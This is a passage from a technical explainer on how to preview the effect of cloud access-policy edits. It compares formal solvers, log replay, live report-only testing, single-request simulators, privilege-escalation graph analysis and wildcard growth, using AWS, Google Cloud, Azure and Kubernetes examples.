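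AWS used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs, to write the part that translates Cedar policies into formulas. The central theorem in *SymCert* (2026), by Emina Torlak of AWS, is that a policy and its formula give the same answer on every well-formed input. This and related theorems imply that a comparison is sound (if it finds no difference, there is none) and complete (if it returns a witness, the witness is real). Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete.

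Soundness is the harder property for a user to check independently, because "no difference" is a claim about every request. A user can test a witness by running that one request against both policies.

Completeness took extra work because a solver can produce examples that are impossible in practice. Torlak describes a learning platform that lets all users take introductory computer science courses. When the analysis checks whether the policy allows any request at all, the solver produces an example with a course called "Lean 101", but the example also makes the category "All" belong to itself, which could never happen in the platform's data. Another program repairs the example, and the proofs guarantee that the repaired version describes a possible situation.

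The proofs assume that the solver and the 566 lines of code for using it are correct. *Lean*, a 2026 presentation on the language, says users also have to trust the encoder, which writes out the formulas for the solver. The service that AWS runs is a separate program, written in Rust rather than Lean. Engineers test it every day by giving it and the Lean version the same random inputs and comparing the results, which is strong evidence that the two agree but not a proof.

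The proofs behind this assurance took 505 hours to write and run to nearly 22,000 lines, compared with about 2,200 for the Lean program itself. Torlak reports that the proofs revealed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. After that work was done, writing and proving five analyses, including the test for equivalence, took one working day. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve.

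The tools have become easier to use since their release. The first public Rust version of the translator dates from November 2025, according to the *cedar policy symcc* entry in Rust Digger, a catalogue of Rust software. Version 4.11.1 of Cedar's main command-line program includes the analysis as a command, so developers no longer need a separate tool.

Researchers have also begun to use the comparison while writing policies. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts Cedar policies from written requirements. A reviewer, either a person or another model, first approves small statements of what the requirements mean. The system turns these into "floors", requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", limits it must not exceed. The solver compares each draft with both. When a draft fails, the model gets feedback on whether to loosen or tighten it, along with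 a witness if there is one. The final policy was equivalent to an independent reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly.

### Tools that compare statements

Some tools compare policies in more depth than a text diff, but without translating them into logical formulas. SkyEye (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) helps security testers find out what a set of AWS credentials can reach, and it can also compare versions of the same policy. AWS keeps up to five versions of a customer-managed policy, only one of which is active. Someone allowed to switch versions can restore the permissions of an old one.

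SkyEye matches the statements of the active version against those of each older version and sorts them into new, kept and removed. Nguyen and colleagues name the fields it looks at: the effect (allow or deny), the actions and resources that a statement covers, and those that it excepts. They argue that this captures details that a line-by-line diff can miss. The listed fields do not include conditions, however, and matching statements does not combine them. A comparison limited to those fields would treat three simple edits as follows:

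| Edit | Comparing the fields | Comparing allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the condition that users may start only their own servers | Kept | Users can start every server |
| Add "allow read cs240/Exam.pdf" to a policy that already allows cs240/\* | New | Nothing changes |
| Delete a deny on reading the payroll | Removed | Depends on whether another rule allows it |

The edit to the server policy is the dangerous one, because a reader would take "kept" to mean that nothing had changed. Comparing statements can miss a grant or report one that doesn't exist, so it cannot replace comparing the allowed requests. It is still a good way to find the cause of a difference. A witness shows that a stranger can now read a file, and a list of changed statements helps the author find the line to fix.

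### Are formal guarantees necessary?

After working through examples, Kaushik (2022) argued in a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The abstract of the talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, describes a simplified version of Zelkova that Kaushik's team had built with an SMT solver. It adds that verification is only as strong as the specification (the statement of what the policy should do) and that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad specifications difficult to write. Kaushik still encouraged organizations to adopt such tools, while staying prudent about their value.

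AWS's own figures partly support the argument. Backes and colleagues counted how often each of Zelkova's three solvers was fastest on a million checks where a matching request existed and a million where none did. The specialized solver for difficult text patterns was fastest 525 times in the first group and never in the second. In their experience, when no matching request exists, the simple parts of the formula are always enough to show it. Most real questions about policies are easy, and a much cruder program would get many of them right.

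Some organizations don't need a solver. An application with 40 roles, 20 actions and 50 folders has 40,000 possible requests. If its rules depend only on these three things, a short program can test every request against both versions of the policy and list every difference. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) recommends a solver for cases where nobody can enumerate the requests. AWS policies are such a case because they use wildcards, address ranges and optional condition keys.

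For policies like those, the objection seems to rest on a mistaken idea of what a preview is for. A reviewer most wants to know when an edit grants nothing, and that has to hold for every possible request. The edits that cause trouble are also the ones the obvious tests miss, as with the message to the queue without a source. A cruder program that is right about most policies will tend to get these wrong. Since ready-made tools answer in a fraction of a second, an organization saves little by accepting the weaker check.

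The objection is stronger against machine-checked proofs that the tool is correct. A company that builds a checker for its own use, as Stedi did, would rarely find it worthwhile to write ten lines of proof for each line of program. Such proofs are easier to justify for AWS, because all its customers depend on the same translation and one undetected error could give thousands of organizations false assurances. The bugs that Torlak's proofs caught show that this risk was real.

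Kaushik's point about specifications applies less to previews than to other uses of Zelkova, because a preview compares an edit with the previous version, and the old policy serves as the specification. Margrave could therefore expose the mistake about teaching assistants without anybody having written a rule about it. But the comparison doesn't show which grants are wanted, so a person has to read the result and judge.

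A solver also cannot detect that the policy's vocabulary is wrong. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who wants her band to be able to download her new album. If the application records that a user is in a band but not which one, a rule that admits band members also admits the members of every other band. They point out that no later check can catch this, because every formula uses the same vocabulary. A preview would show that band members can download the album, and the musician would approve the rule.

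## Replaying past requests against the new policy

An exact comparison can prove that an edit removes access, but it cannot show whether anyone was using that access. At Uber, the owner of an important gateway service accidentally changed its access policy, and Uber Eats customers could no longer modify their orders. In 2025, Uber engineers described a tool they had built to catch such mistakes before they take effect.

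The tool relies on replay, which means running recorded past requests against a proposed policy to see which answers change. If *L* is the set of requests in the log, a replay reports

*newly allowed:* requests in both *L* and *granted*

*newly refused:* requests in both *L* and *revoked*

People and programs seldom keep trying things that fail, so a typical log contains mostly requests that the old rules allowed. Replaying the log can show a good deal about what a policy change revokes but very little about what it grants.

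### How Google Cloud replays an edit

Google Cloud offers replay to its customers through a tool called Policy Simulator. Resources there form a tree: an organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain things like databases and storage buckets. An allow policy on any of these gives principals roles, which are bundles of permissions, and everything lower in the tree inherits them. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, a simulation has four steps:

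1. Fetch the access logs of the last 90 days from the project or organization.
2. Evaluate each logged request under the current allow policies, including inherited ones and those lower in the tree.
3. Evaluate each request again with the proposed policy in place.
4. List the requests whose answers differ.

The second step is necessary even if the log records whether each request succeeded, because those results reflect the rules in force at the time. Suppose an edit took away Maya's access to a database in March, and an administrator simulates an unrelated edit in April. Comparing the simulated results with the logged ones would make the April edit appear to revoke access that Maya had already lost in March.

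The label on each result depends on both evaluations:

| Current policy | Proposed policy: allowed | Proposed policy: refused | Proposed policy: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Not listed | Access revoked | Access potentially revoked |
| Refused | Access gained | Not listed | Access potentially gained |
| Unknown | Access potentially gained | Access potentially revoked | Access unknown, if the edit might matter |

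An answer is unknown when the person running the simulation lacks permission to see a role, a policy or the members of a group. It is also unknown when the grant depends on a condition, because the simulator does not evaluate conditions. An edit that only loosens a condition can therefore leave the answer unknown under both the old and new policies.

Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* shows a sample result for a user who is about to lose a role on a project. The user would certainly lose permission to update the project. The loss of permission to view it is only "potential", because whoever ran the simulation could not read the policies higher in the tree. The result also lists eight removed permissions that the simulator could not test, including seven for stored files, such as permission to read and delete them.

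That gap is serious because the simulator supports storage buckets but not the files inside them. If an administrator removes a payroll program's permission to read files, the permission is listed as untested, even if the program reads those files every hour.

Simulations are also limited in size and fail if the project or organization has more than 5,000 access logs for the period. Google Cloud's command reference, *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, instead describes a replay of the most recent 1,000 logs. Each run's summary gives the number of logs it covered and their oldest and newest dates. One sample run on January 15, 2021, replayed 1,319 logs, the newest from January 12. Of these, 1,169 gave the same result, 149 gave a different one, and one caused an error.

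### Replay for other types of policy

Google Cloud has separate simulators for four types of policy, and they do not all work the same way:

| Type | What the policy does | How the simulator tests an edit | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gives roles to principals | Replays requests under the old and new policies | Gained, revoked or unknown |
| Deny | Blocks permissions | Replays requests under the new policy and compares them with the logged results | Revoked only |
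| Principal access boundary | Limits which resources a principal can reach | Considers logged requests under the old and new limits | Gained or revoked |
| Organization | Restricts how teams may configure resources | Checks existing resources, without using access logs | Resources that break the new rule |

The simulator for each of the first three policy types evaluates only that type, so an edit to an allow policy can appear as "access gained" even when a deny policy still blocks the request.

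The simulator for deny policies also does not replay past requests under the current rules. Google Cloud explains that the simulator reports a revocation if the latest attempt succeeded and either the proposed change or another deny policy now blocks it. If somebody added another deny policy after that attempt, the report may include revocations that the proposed change did not cause.

The organization-policy simulator checks existing resources against a proposed rule instead of replaying past requests. In an example from Google Cloud's *Test organization policy changes with Policy Simulator*, a rule requires a security check on every new cluster (a group of servers), and the simulator lists two existing clusters that lack it. An administrator can then fix them, make exceptions or narrow the rule before enforcing it.

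### A replay that misses a new delete permission

The following example is illustrative. A company keeps its invoices in one folder, and an administrator tidies up the policy:

```
- allow  finance, contractors, billing-program  read, write          invoices/*
+ allow  finance                                read, write, delete  invoices/*
```

The log for the last 90 days holds 10,000 requests for invoices:

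| Request | Times in the log | Old rule | New rule | Replay reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff read or write | 9,960 | allowed | allowed | No change |
| Billing program reads or writes | 40 | allowed | refused | 40 revoked |
| Contractors read or write | 0 | allowed | refused | Nothing |
| Finance staff delete | 0 | refused | allowed | Nothing |

Replaying past requests reveals the urgent problem, which is that the edit would stop billing. Only 40 requests (0.4%) would fail, but all of them come from the program that sends out the bills. The number of refused requests is a poor measure of an edit like this, so the administrator needs to see which programs and people make them.

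The same replay does not show that every member of the finance staff could now delete every invoice. Nobody has tried to delete one, so the log contains no request whose answer could change. A longer log would help only if it included such an attempt.

An exact comparison finds the delete permission and both revocations, but it doesn't show that the billing program depends on invoices while the contractors have not opened one in three months. Exact comparison is therefore the better method for finding grants, and replay for judging revocations.

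Uber's practice fits this division. About 10% of its employees' manual policy changes remove a grant, and the tool starts a replay automatically only for those. Uber's engineers say a large portion of the other 90% could grant more than intended. Replay can reveal that excess access only if somebody already tried to use it and was denied.

Google Cloud partly fills the gap by showing a second comparison beside the replay in its web console. The console counts the permissions the edited roles add and remove, and lets the user compare the two lists. A delete permission that nobody has used would appear in this comparison. However, the count excludes inherited roles, so it may show a permission as added when the principal already had it from a folder higher up.

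An organization that has both methods should usually start with the exact comparison. If the two policies are equivalent, replay is unnecessary. If the edit only grants access, a person has to read the grants, and replay adds little. If the edit revokes any access, replay is also needed to find out who still uses it. The invoice edit both grants and revokes access, so an approver would need both results.

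Requests that a replay lists as newly allowed are still worth reviewing, because each one was denied when it was made. The requester may have been a program that has been failing for lack of a permission, or a person looking for data they should not see.

### How Uber keeps replay fast

The log in the invoice example is too large for Google's simulator. Uber's engineers had far larger logs and wanted an answer in under a minute. They store only the caller, action and resource of each request, and keep each distinct combination once. If the billing program's 40 requests had all been reads and writes of the same eight invoices, Uber's method would keep 16 records, one read and one write for each invoice.

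Because of this saving, a report built from these records can show that a program uses a permission, but not how often. The tool also cannot yet simulate rules that depend on attributes of the caller or resource, because the system that runs the simulation may not have access to those attributes.

A report takes about 30 seconds. The person making the change can wait for it or submit without it, and a reviewer can rerun the replay in case other edits have made the first result out of date. The reviewer can also replay several pending changes together, because two edits that are harmless separately can cut off a program's access when combined, as when each removes one of the two rules that grant it.

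### Trying a policy on live sign-ins

Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can test a policy on new requests instead of past ones. Its conditional access policies set what a sign-in requires, such as a second login factor or a company-managed device. When an administrator puts a policy in report-only mode, Entra evaluates it at every real sign-in and logs the result without enforcing it. To test an edit, Microsoft recommends applying it to a report-only copy of the current policy and comparing the results of the two.

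Evaluating the new policy at live sign-ins solves a problem that Google's simulator has with conditions, because the service has the user's location and device and can check conditions on them. Some outcomes are still unknown, such as when the new policy would require a second factor. The log then shows "user action required", since nobody can know whether the user would have supplied it.

With report-only mode, the administrator has to wait for sign-ins to happen, and one of the views Microsoft provides goes back a month at most. Like replay, report-only mode can miss grants, because a sign-in that nobody attempts leaves no result. It can also disrupt users. A policy that requires a compliant device can repeatedly prompt people on phones and Macs to choose a certificate, even though the policy isn't in force.

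### Testing one request at a time

Other tools test a request that the user makes up. Entra's What If tool simulates one sign-in and lists the policies that would apply and those that would not, with a reason for each. It suits rare situations that logs are unlikely to contain, such as a director signing in from an unfamiliar country.

The result depends on how completely the tester describes the request. In Microsoft's example, a policy applies to all users who open Office 365 from the United States when the sign-in risk is high. If the tester enters only a user's name, the older version of the tool shows that the policy applies, but the new version, now in public preview, shows that it doesn't. The new version also needs the application, location and risk to show that the policy applies. If the policy blocks sign-ins, a tester who leaves out the risk in the new version may wrongly conclude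 that the user can sign in.

AWS has a simulator for single requests too. The user selects a principal or pastes in a draft policy, then chooses actions and resources. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* explains that the tool returns "allowed" or "denied" for each pair of action and resource and usually identifies the responsible policy. The user can also exclude an attached policy to see the result without it. The simulator uses no condition values from real traffic, and it does not support resource control policies, one of the six layers that can decide an AWS request.

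Missing values are a problem here as well. According to AWS's *How to simulate policies*, if the user gives no value for a condition key, the simulator returns an implicit deny and lists the missing key. That default is sensible for most conditions but wrong for the queue edit with ForAllValues, where the dangerous request is the one that lacks the key. If the simulator applies this rule to ForAllValues too, it would report "denied" for a message that the real service accepts. AWS advises users to check the simulator's results against the live environment.

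Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, has a simpler command. An administrator can type `kubectl auth can-i list secrets --namespace dev --as dave` to check whether Dave can list the passwords and keys stored in the development area, and the command prints "yes" or "no". Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes the command as querying the rules of the running system, so an administrator has to apply an edit, preferably on a test system, before checking its effect.

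Kubernetes' *kubectl auth can-i* also describes an option that lists everything a user may do in one area. Comparing that list before and after an edit may miss some access changes. Red Hat's *SelfSubjectRulesReview [authorization.k8s.io/v1]*, which documents the underlying function, warns that the list may be incomplete.

Single-request testers work best when the analyst already knows which request to worry about. A solver can supply that request as the witness from an exact comparison of the two policies. The analyst then enters it in the tester, which confirms the grant and often shows which rule caused it.

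### When an empty replay means little

If no answers change, Google's command prints "No access changes found in the replay". It can print this after replaying thousands of relevant requests or none at all, so the reader has to know what the log contained.

A 90-day log can miss a job that runs once a quarter. If the job runs on October 1 and January 1, a window that ends on December 31 starts on October 3 and doesn't include it. If an administrator removed the job's access that day, the replay would show no newly denied requests, but the job would fail the next morning. Uber keeps only 30 days of logs for its finer-grained rules, so even a monthly job can fall outside the window. For annual tasks such as tax reports, the people who run them need to keep a separate list.

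The log window may also end well before the simulation. For deny policies, the gap is usually one day but can reach 10. For principal access boundaries, it can reach 15 days, according to Google Cloud. The replay may therefore miss a program that started running last week.

**Requests that the simulators leave out.** The simulator for principal access boundaries reviews only Google accounts and service accounts, which are accounts for programs. A user can also give a program a short-lived token that carries some of the user's storage permissions. If the user loses access, the program does too, but Google's simulators do not report the program's loss.

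When the log contains too few requests to be reliable, an organization can introduce the change gradually. For service control policies, AWS recommends checking which services each account has used, then moving accounts under the new policy one at a time or in small numbers. Uber released its policies in stages but found that this was not enough, because a badly configured rollback trigger or an unusual traffic pattern could let a faulty policy reach every server.

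**New principals.** A new employee or program has no past requests, so replay cannot test its access. This is also when people tend to guess which permissions a program will need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand, and found that 99.02% of the privileges in policies with wildcards could be removed. Many tools that suggest tighter policies learn from logs or observed behavior, so they are of little use until the application is already running with whatever access its author first gave it.

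## Finding access that the change makes possible indirectly or later

An exact comparison covers every request that an edit would allow as soon as it takes effect. Some of those requests change who has access, so a person allowed to make them can gain further access. Suppose an edit lets Ana, an analyst, add members to groups. The access difference is a single, routine-looking line, but Ana could add herself to the payroll group and then read everyone's salary. This is indirect access, meaning access that a principal lacks but can obtain by using a permission it holds.

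Permission to edit policies can have the same effect, since Ana could rewrite the ones that apply to her. Permission to assign a role to a program can too, if Ana controls what the program does. The program could then use the role's access on her behalf.

In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for ways that permissions pass from one holder to another. They sorted the results into 219 templates. Each template names two types of entity, such as a group and a user, and the operations that pass permissions from the first to the second.

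| How a principal gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the access system for them | Attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| It uses another service to make the request | Updating a deployment that sets a program's role | 149 |
| It inherits them | Joining a group | 6 |
| It runs code under another identity | Changing a program's code | 42 |
| It takes over credentials | Creating a key for another user | 7 |

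A reviewer who looks only for edits to users, groups and policies could miss most of the 219 templates, because 191 of them work through some other service or program.

### Computing what a principal can reach

Indirect access is easiest to compute on a graph. Each principal is a node, and an edge runs from one principal to another if the first can act with the second's permissions. SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025), a guide to the graph tool BloodHound, requires every edge to be one-way and to follow the direction of access.

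The following example is illustrative. A company has five principals, and only the payroll role can read salaries. An edit lets Ana change the code of a program that produces reports:

```
  reporting program  can become  release role
  release role       can become  payroll role
  backup role        can become  payroll role
+ Ana                can become  reporting program
```

To find everything Ana can reach, the analysis starts with Ana alone and adds every principal she can become. It then adds every principal that those can become, and stops when a round adds nothing. After the edit, the first round adds the reporting program, the second adds the release role, the third adds the payroll role, and the fourth adds nothing.

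| Starting from | Reachable before | Reachable after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ana, reporting program, release role, payroll role |
| Reporting program | Reporting program, release role, payroll role | No change |
| Release role | Release role, payroll role | No change |
| Payroll role | Payroll role | No change |
| Backup role | Backup role, payroll role | No change |

The change immediately lets Ana edit the reporting program and indirectly lets her obtain the salaries. She cannot reach the backup role, because the edge runs from that role to the payroll role.

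For a single added edge from *u* to *v*, there is a short rule. Counting every principal as able to reach itself, *x* gains the ability to reach *y* exactly when

*x could already reach u, and v could already reach y, and x could not already reach y*.

Suppose the edit had instead let the payroll role become the backup role. The reporting program and the release role could already reach the payroll role, so they could then reach the backup role too, even though nobody edited their policies. A preview therefore has to compute what every principal can reach, including those not named in the edit.

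Drawing the edges correctly is harder than following them. An edge exists only if all the layers of rules allow the step, and some steps need two permissions at once. New permissions can also open new edges. Hu and Khurshid handle this by alternately passing permissions along the open edges and checking whether the starting principal now holds a permission that opens another edge. The process must end because the list of permissions is finite and the principal's set only grows. On a real configuration with 251 entities and 27,939 connections, it took less than 40 seconds.

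Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, point out that an AWS principal can lose one permission while gaining another by attaching a policy that contains both allows and denies. The order of the steps can then matter, and a method that assumes access only grows may get the answer wrong.

### The 1976 result and its limits

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a program could always determine if a right might leak. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if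 some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that lacked it.

They proved that the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. The proof shows that the commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Subjects stand for the cells of the machine's memory and rights for the symbols stored there, and creating a subject adds memory. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A general method for predicting whether that right will leak would therefore also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

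Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors elsewhere in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, but the theorem stands. They also proved that the question remains undecidable for a specific subject, object and right. Approvers usually need to answer this kind of question, such as whether Ana could ever read the salary file.

The theorem does not rule out analyzing a particular company's rules. Harrison and colleagues stressed that a program might still decide the question for one system or a whole class of systems. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the question can be decided in the same year.

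| Restriction | Can a program always answer? | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No time limit is enough |
| Nobody can create subjects or objects | Yes | Probably exponential |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | Probably exponential across all such systems |
| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes | Proportional to the system's size |

The five-principal example is easy because its list of principals is fixed and access only accumulates. A cloud tool that makes both assumptions can give an exact answer for its graph, but that answer may be wrong for the real cloud, where a principal may be able to create a new role or take a kind of step that the tool does not include.

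Another option is to limit the number of steps the search covers. Shevrin and Margalit built a tool that looks for chains of steps leading to a chosen target, and a security team at a large financial institution tried it on about 100 AWS accounts. Of the team's 141 requests, 99 returned at least one chain and 42 returned nothing within ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit report that the targets in those 42 cases were in fact unreachable, but the search did not prove this because it could have missed a longer chain.

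Ten steps was a generous limit for that institution. About 60% of the chains had a single step, and only two had five. But Hu and Khurshid's two real configurations both contained chains of five steps or more, so a limit of three or four would risk missing chains. Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that their model leaves out some AWS features and simplifies others, so it can miss chains and report false ones.

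When a preview finds no indirect access, it should report how many steps it searched and which kinds of step it considered. These tools rarely justify the much stronger claim that no indirect access exists.

Harrison and colleagues also proposed something close to a preview, in which an owner hypothetically enters a right in the table before giving it away and tests whether it could then leak further. They advised removing trusted subjects from the table first, because an owner who is free to hand out a right makes every case look unsafe. Similarly, an analyst can ignore what cloud administrators might choose to do, since they could grant anyone any permission, but should still report any path by which somebody else could become an administrator.

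### How Amazon searches across resources

AWS has combined the graph with exact policy analysis. In 2024, Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, described Security Invariants, a tool that AWS runs on its own services before launch. It works in four steps:

1. A scanner records the configuration of every resource in the chosen accounts.
2. The tool builds a graph of the resources, their settings and the connections between them.
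3. Zelkova, the solver-based policy analyzer, determines which access edges the policies really permit.
4. Apache Jena, an open-source reasoning program, runs more than 100 security checks as queries on the graph.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three roles. The first can become the second, the second can become the third, and the third can attach policies to the first. Anyone who holds the first role can therefore give it any permission, up to full administrator access. The problem isn't visible from any one of these permissions alone, and an edit that adds any one of them when the other two already exist completes the loop.

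The tool can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours by running many reviews in parallel. Xu and colleagues found that review time grows roughly in proportion to the number of resources, but individual reviews vary widely. One with 646,631 resources took about four and a half hours, while another with 107,809 took more than eight and a half. The smallest of their twelve detailed examples, with 1,400 resources, took over five minutes. These times are short enough for a review before launch but long for an engineer who wants to check one edit.

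The engineers who build each service must fix every finding or show that it does no harm. They marked 7.0% of findings as not useful:

| Reason | Share of all findings |
|---|---|
| Another control already removed the risk | 5.2% |
| The resource was only for testing | 1.7% |
| The finding was wrong | 0.1% |

The 0.1% error rate is impressive, but it covers all the tool's checks, including simple ones for missing encryption or logging. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate rate for chains of access, and they did not measure how many real problems the tool missed. For a preview, missing a chain is worse than giving a false warning, because an approver can investigate a false warning but has no reason to look for a chain that nobody reported.

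### Known errors in two graph tools

BloodHound maps access in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. Its developers had assumed that the owner of an account or computer could always change the permissions on it, so the tool drew edges from owners to the things they owned. SpecterOps' *Do You Own Your Permissions, or Do Your Permissions Own You?* (2025) describes a customer who turned on a setting that blocks owners' automatic rights but still saw the same warnings. The edges were false, and BloodHound's developers had not known the setting existed. A preview built on that graph would have wrongly shown that the fix changed nothing.

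PMapper does a similar job for AWS. According to its documentation, *Principal Mapper*, it models users and roles as a directed graph. When somebody asks whether a user can perform an action, PMapper also checks the other users and roles that the user could reach. NCC Group's *Releases* lists fixes to how PMapper interprets policies, including its mishandling of deny rules in group policies and a case in which it wrongly classed a principal as an administrator.

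In September 2021, the security firm Bishop Fox tested PMapper and three similar tools. None of the four fully handled the conditions in policies, according to Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*. A tool that ignores a condition may report a path that nobody can use, and Bishop Fox found that poor handling of conditions also causes tools to miss real paths. Only PMapper took service control policies into account.

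Hu and Khurshid more recently tested how often PMapper misses a path. It missed 12% of 500 generated cases, 29% of 31 public ones, and both cases from real companies. Their own tool missed none. They attribute PMapper's misses to its model, which they say does not cover running code under another identity at all. That seems too strong, since Bishop Fox had found that PMapper caught some such paths, but the miss rates are high either way.

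The perfect score of Hu and Khurshid's tool also warrants some caution, because a language model generated the 500 cases from published descriptions of known techniques, which are also among the sources for the tool's templates. The evaluation included only two real configurations. Hu and Khurshid note that new AWS services may need new templates, so the tool could start missing paths as AWS grows.

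Both research tools suit previews. Hu and Khurshid suggest running theirs on every configuration change before deployment. Shevrin and Margalit's tool works from a file that describes the accounts, so a user can edit the file to test a change without applying it. With either tool, the analyst should run the search on both the old and new rules and report only the paths that differ. Otherwise, the path that the change creates will be hard to find among those that have existed for years.

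### Access that arrives without another edit

An edit can also grant access to things that do not exist yet. If a policy lets a role perform every action that matches a wildcard, the role gains any matching action the cloud provider adds later, without anyone editing the policy again.

Microsoft's Azure cloud illustrates this well. A role there has a list of allowed actions and a list of exclusions, both of which can contain wildcards. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, computes the result from Microsoft's catalog of actions:

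*effective = (actions in the catalog that match an allowed pattern) − (actions that match an exclusion)*

In one of Parisel's examples, a role may perform every action in the service "Microsoft.AAD" except reading and deleting. That left five actions in the 2025 catalog. If Microsoft adds another action that neither reads nor deletes, the role will be able to perform it too.

An exact comparison can account for actions added later, even at the time of the edit, if it treats action names as free text, because a wildcard then covers names that nobody has used yet. A report that replaces the wildcard with the current list of actions loses that information, so it should include the list's date and a note that the role will also gain any later action whose name matches the wildcard.

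Parisel also measured how broad a wildcard is. He splits each action's name at the dots and slashes and counts how many leading parts two actions share. A wildcard's score, which he calls its ultrametric diameter, is the lowest count for any two actions it matches, so a low score means a broad wildcard. For example, "Microsoft.Net\*ps/delete" matches deleting backups in a storage service and deleting security groups in a network service. These actions share only the first part, "Microsoft", so the wildcard's score is 1.

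For each of the 15,481 actions in the catalog on June 6, 2025, a program generated wildcards from the action's name and searched for the broadest one. About half of the resulting pairs of actions crossed from one service to another and scored 1. Most of the rest stayed within one service but were still broad, and scored 2. Fewer than 3% scored 3 or more. The median score was 0.98, which is a fraction because Parisel interpolated between whole numbers.

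These figures describe the worst wildcards someone could plausibly write, and real Azure roles may contain far fewer of them. Parisel identifies the growth of existing wildcards as a problem, but he examined the catalog on a single date, so the study does not show how quickly roles gain actions this way. A wildcard that spans several services presumably grows faster, since it can pick up new actions from each.

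**Policies that the provider maintains.** AWS offers ready-made policies that customers can attach to users, groups and roles but cannot edit. When AWS changes a policy, the change affects everything the policy is attached to. AWS is most likely to make a change when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. AWS says customers receive the new version "automatically and immediately" and presents this as a benefit, which it is for an auditor who needs to see every service, including future ones.

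Someone who approved AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy in 2019 approved a list of actions that AWS has since changed more than a hundred times. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess*, a page that tracks the policy's history, has recorded 113 versions since 2019, which is more than one a month. It lists the latest change as October 30, 2026, and counts 3,061 actions in the current version, number 191. IAMTrail rates the policy as high risk because holders can read stored secrets, partly through wildcards such as "ssm:Get\*".

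A preview that runs only when the customer edits a file would miss all of those changes. To catch them, an organization can save the effective permissions it approved, recompute them on a schedule from the provider's current policies and catalog, and send any difference to the original approver. AWS recommends that customers write their own, narrower policies. If a customer instead copied ReadOnlyAccess into its own policy, AWS's edits would no longer affect it, but the copy's wildcards would still match new actions unless the customer replaced them with explicit action names.

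## Summarizing the difference in a few statements

An exact comparison can determine every request that an edit grants, but nobody could read the full list. There are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. An edit that makes one bucket public allows requests from all of these accounts and addresses, for every file in the bucket. A preview has to summarize these requests in a few statements that a person can judge.

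A solver's short results don't summarize the difference. A witness is one request from the set and, as with the course folder, may not be the most serious one. A yes-or-no answer covers every request, but it is useful only to someone who knew what to ask.

### Why AWS stopped asking users for a specification

Zelkova, the AWS policy analyzer, originally took a policy and a specification and returned yes or no. A developer would write the policy, and a security engineer had to write the specification of what was acceptable before Zelkova could check anything. A "yes" didn't show whether the specification was the right one, or whether the engineer had written it correctly.

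AWS concluded that most customers would never write specifications, so its program now produces statements that are true of the policy, and a person decides whether each one should be true. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) describes this as replacing the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Each statement is called a finding and covers a group of requests.

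Within five years, AWS's use of the new approach grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. This growth shows that the analysis takes little compute and is easy to turn on, but not that people read the findings, because the service reruns the analysis automatically whenever a policy changes.

### From nine groups of requests to three findings

Backes and colleagues explain their method with a policy that depends on two facts about a request: the private network it comes from and the organization that makes it. In simplified notation:

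```
allow  anyone  if the network is A or B
allow  anyone  if the organization is 2
deny   anyone  if the network is B and the organization is not 1
```

The policy names two networks and two organizations. Any other network is the same to it as any other, and so is any other organization. All possible requests therefore fall into nine groups, and every request in a group gets the same answer:

| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
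|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

Reporting the five allowed groups would be accurate but wordy. The top row needs three statements, even though the organization makes no difference there. The number of groups also multiplies with more facts and named values, and checking every group becomes slow.

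Stratified abstraction avoids this by starting with the broadest possible finding and narrowing it only when necessary. It works through a queue of candidate findings:

1. Put "any network, any organization" in the queue.
2. Take the next candidate and ask Zelkova whether the policy allows some request in it that none of its narrower versions covers.
3. If so, keep the candidate as a finding.
4. If not, add its narrower versions to the queue, leaving out any that a kept finding already covers.
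5. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the example, the first candidate fails. A request that only this candidate covers would have to come from an unnamed network and an unnamed organization, and the policy denies all such requests. The algorithm then narrows one fact at a time:

| Candidate | Request that only this candidate covers | Policy's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network, any organization | Unnamed network, unnamed organization | denied | Narrow it |
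| Network A | Network A, unnamed organization | allowed | Keep |
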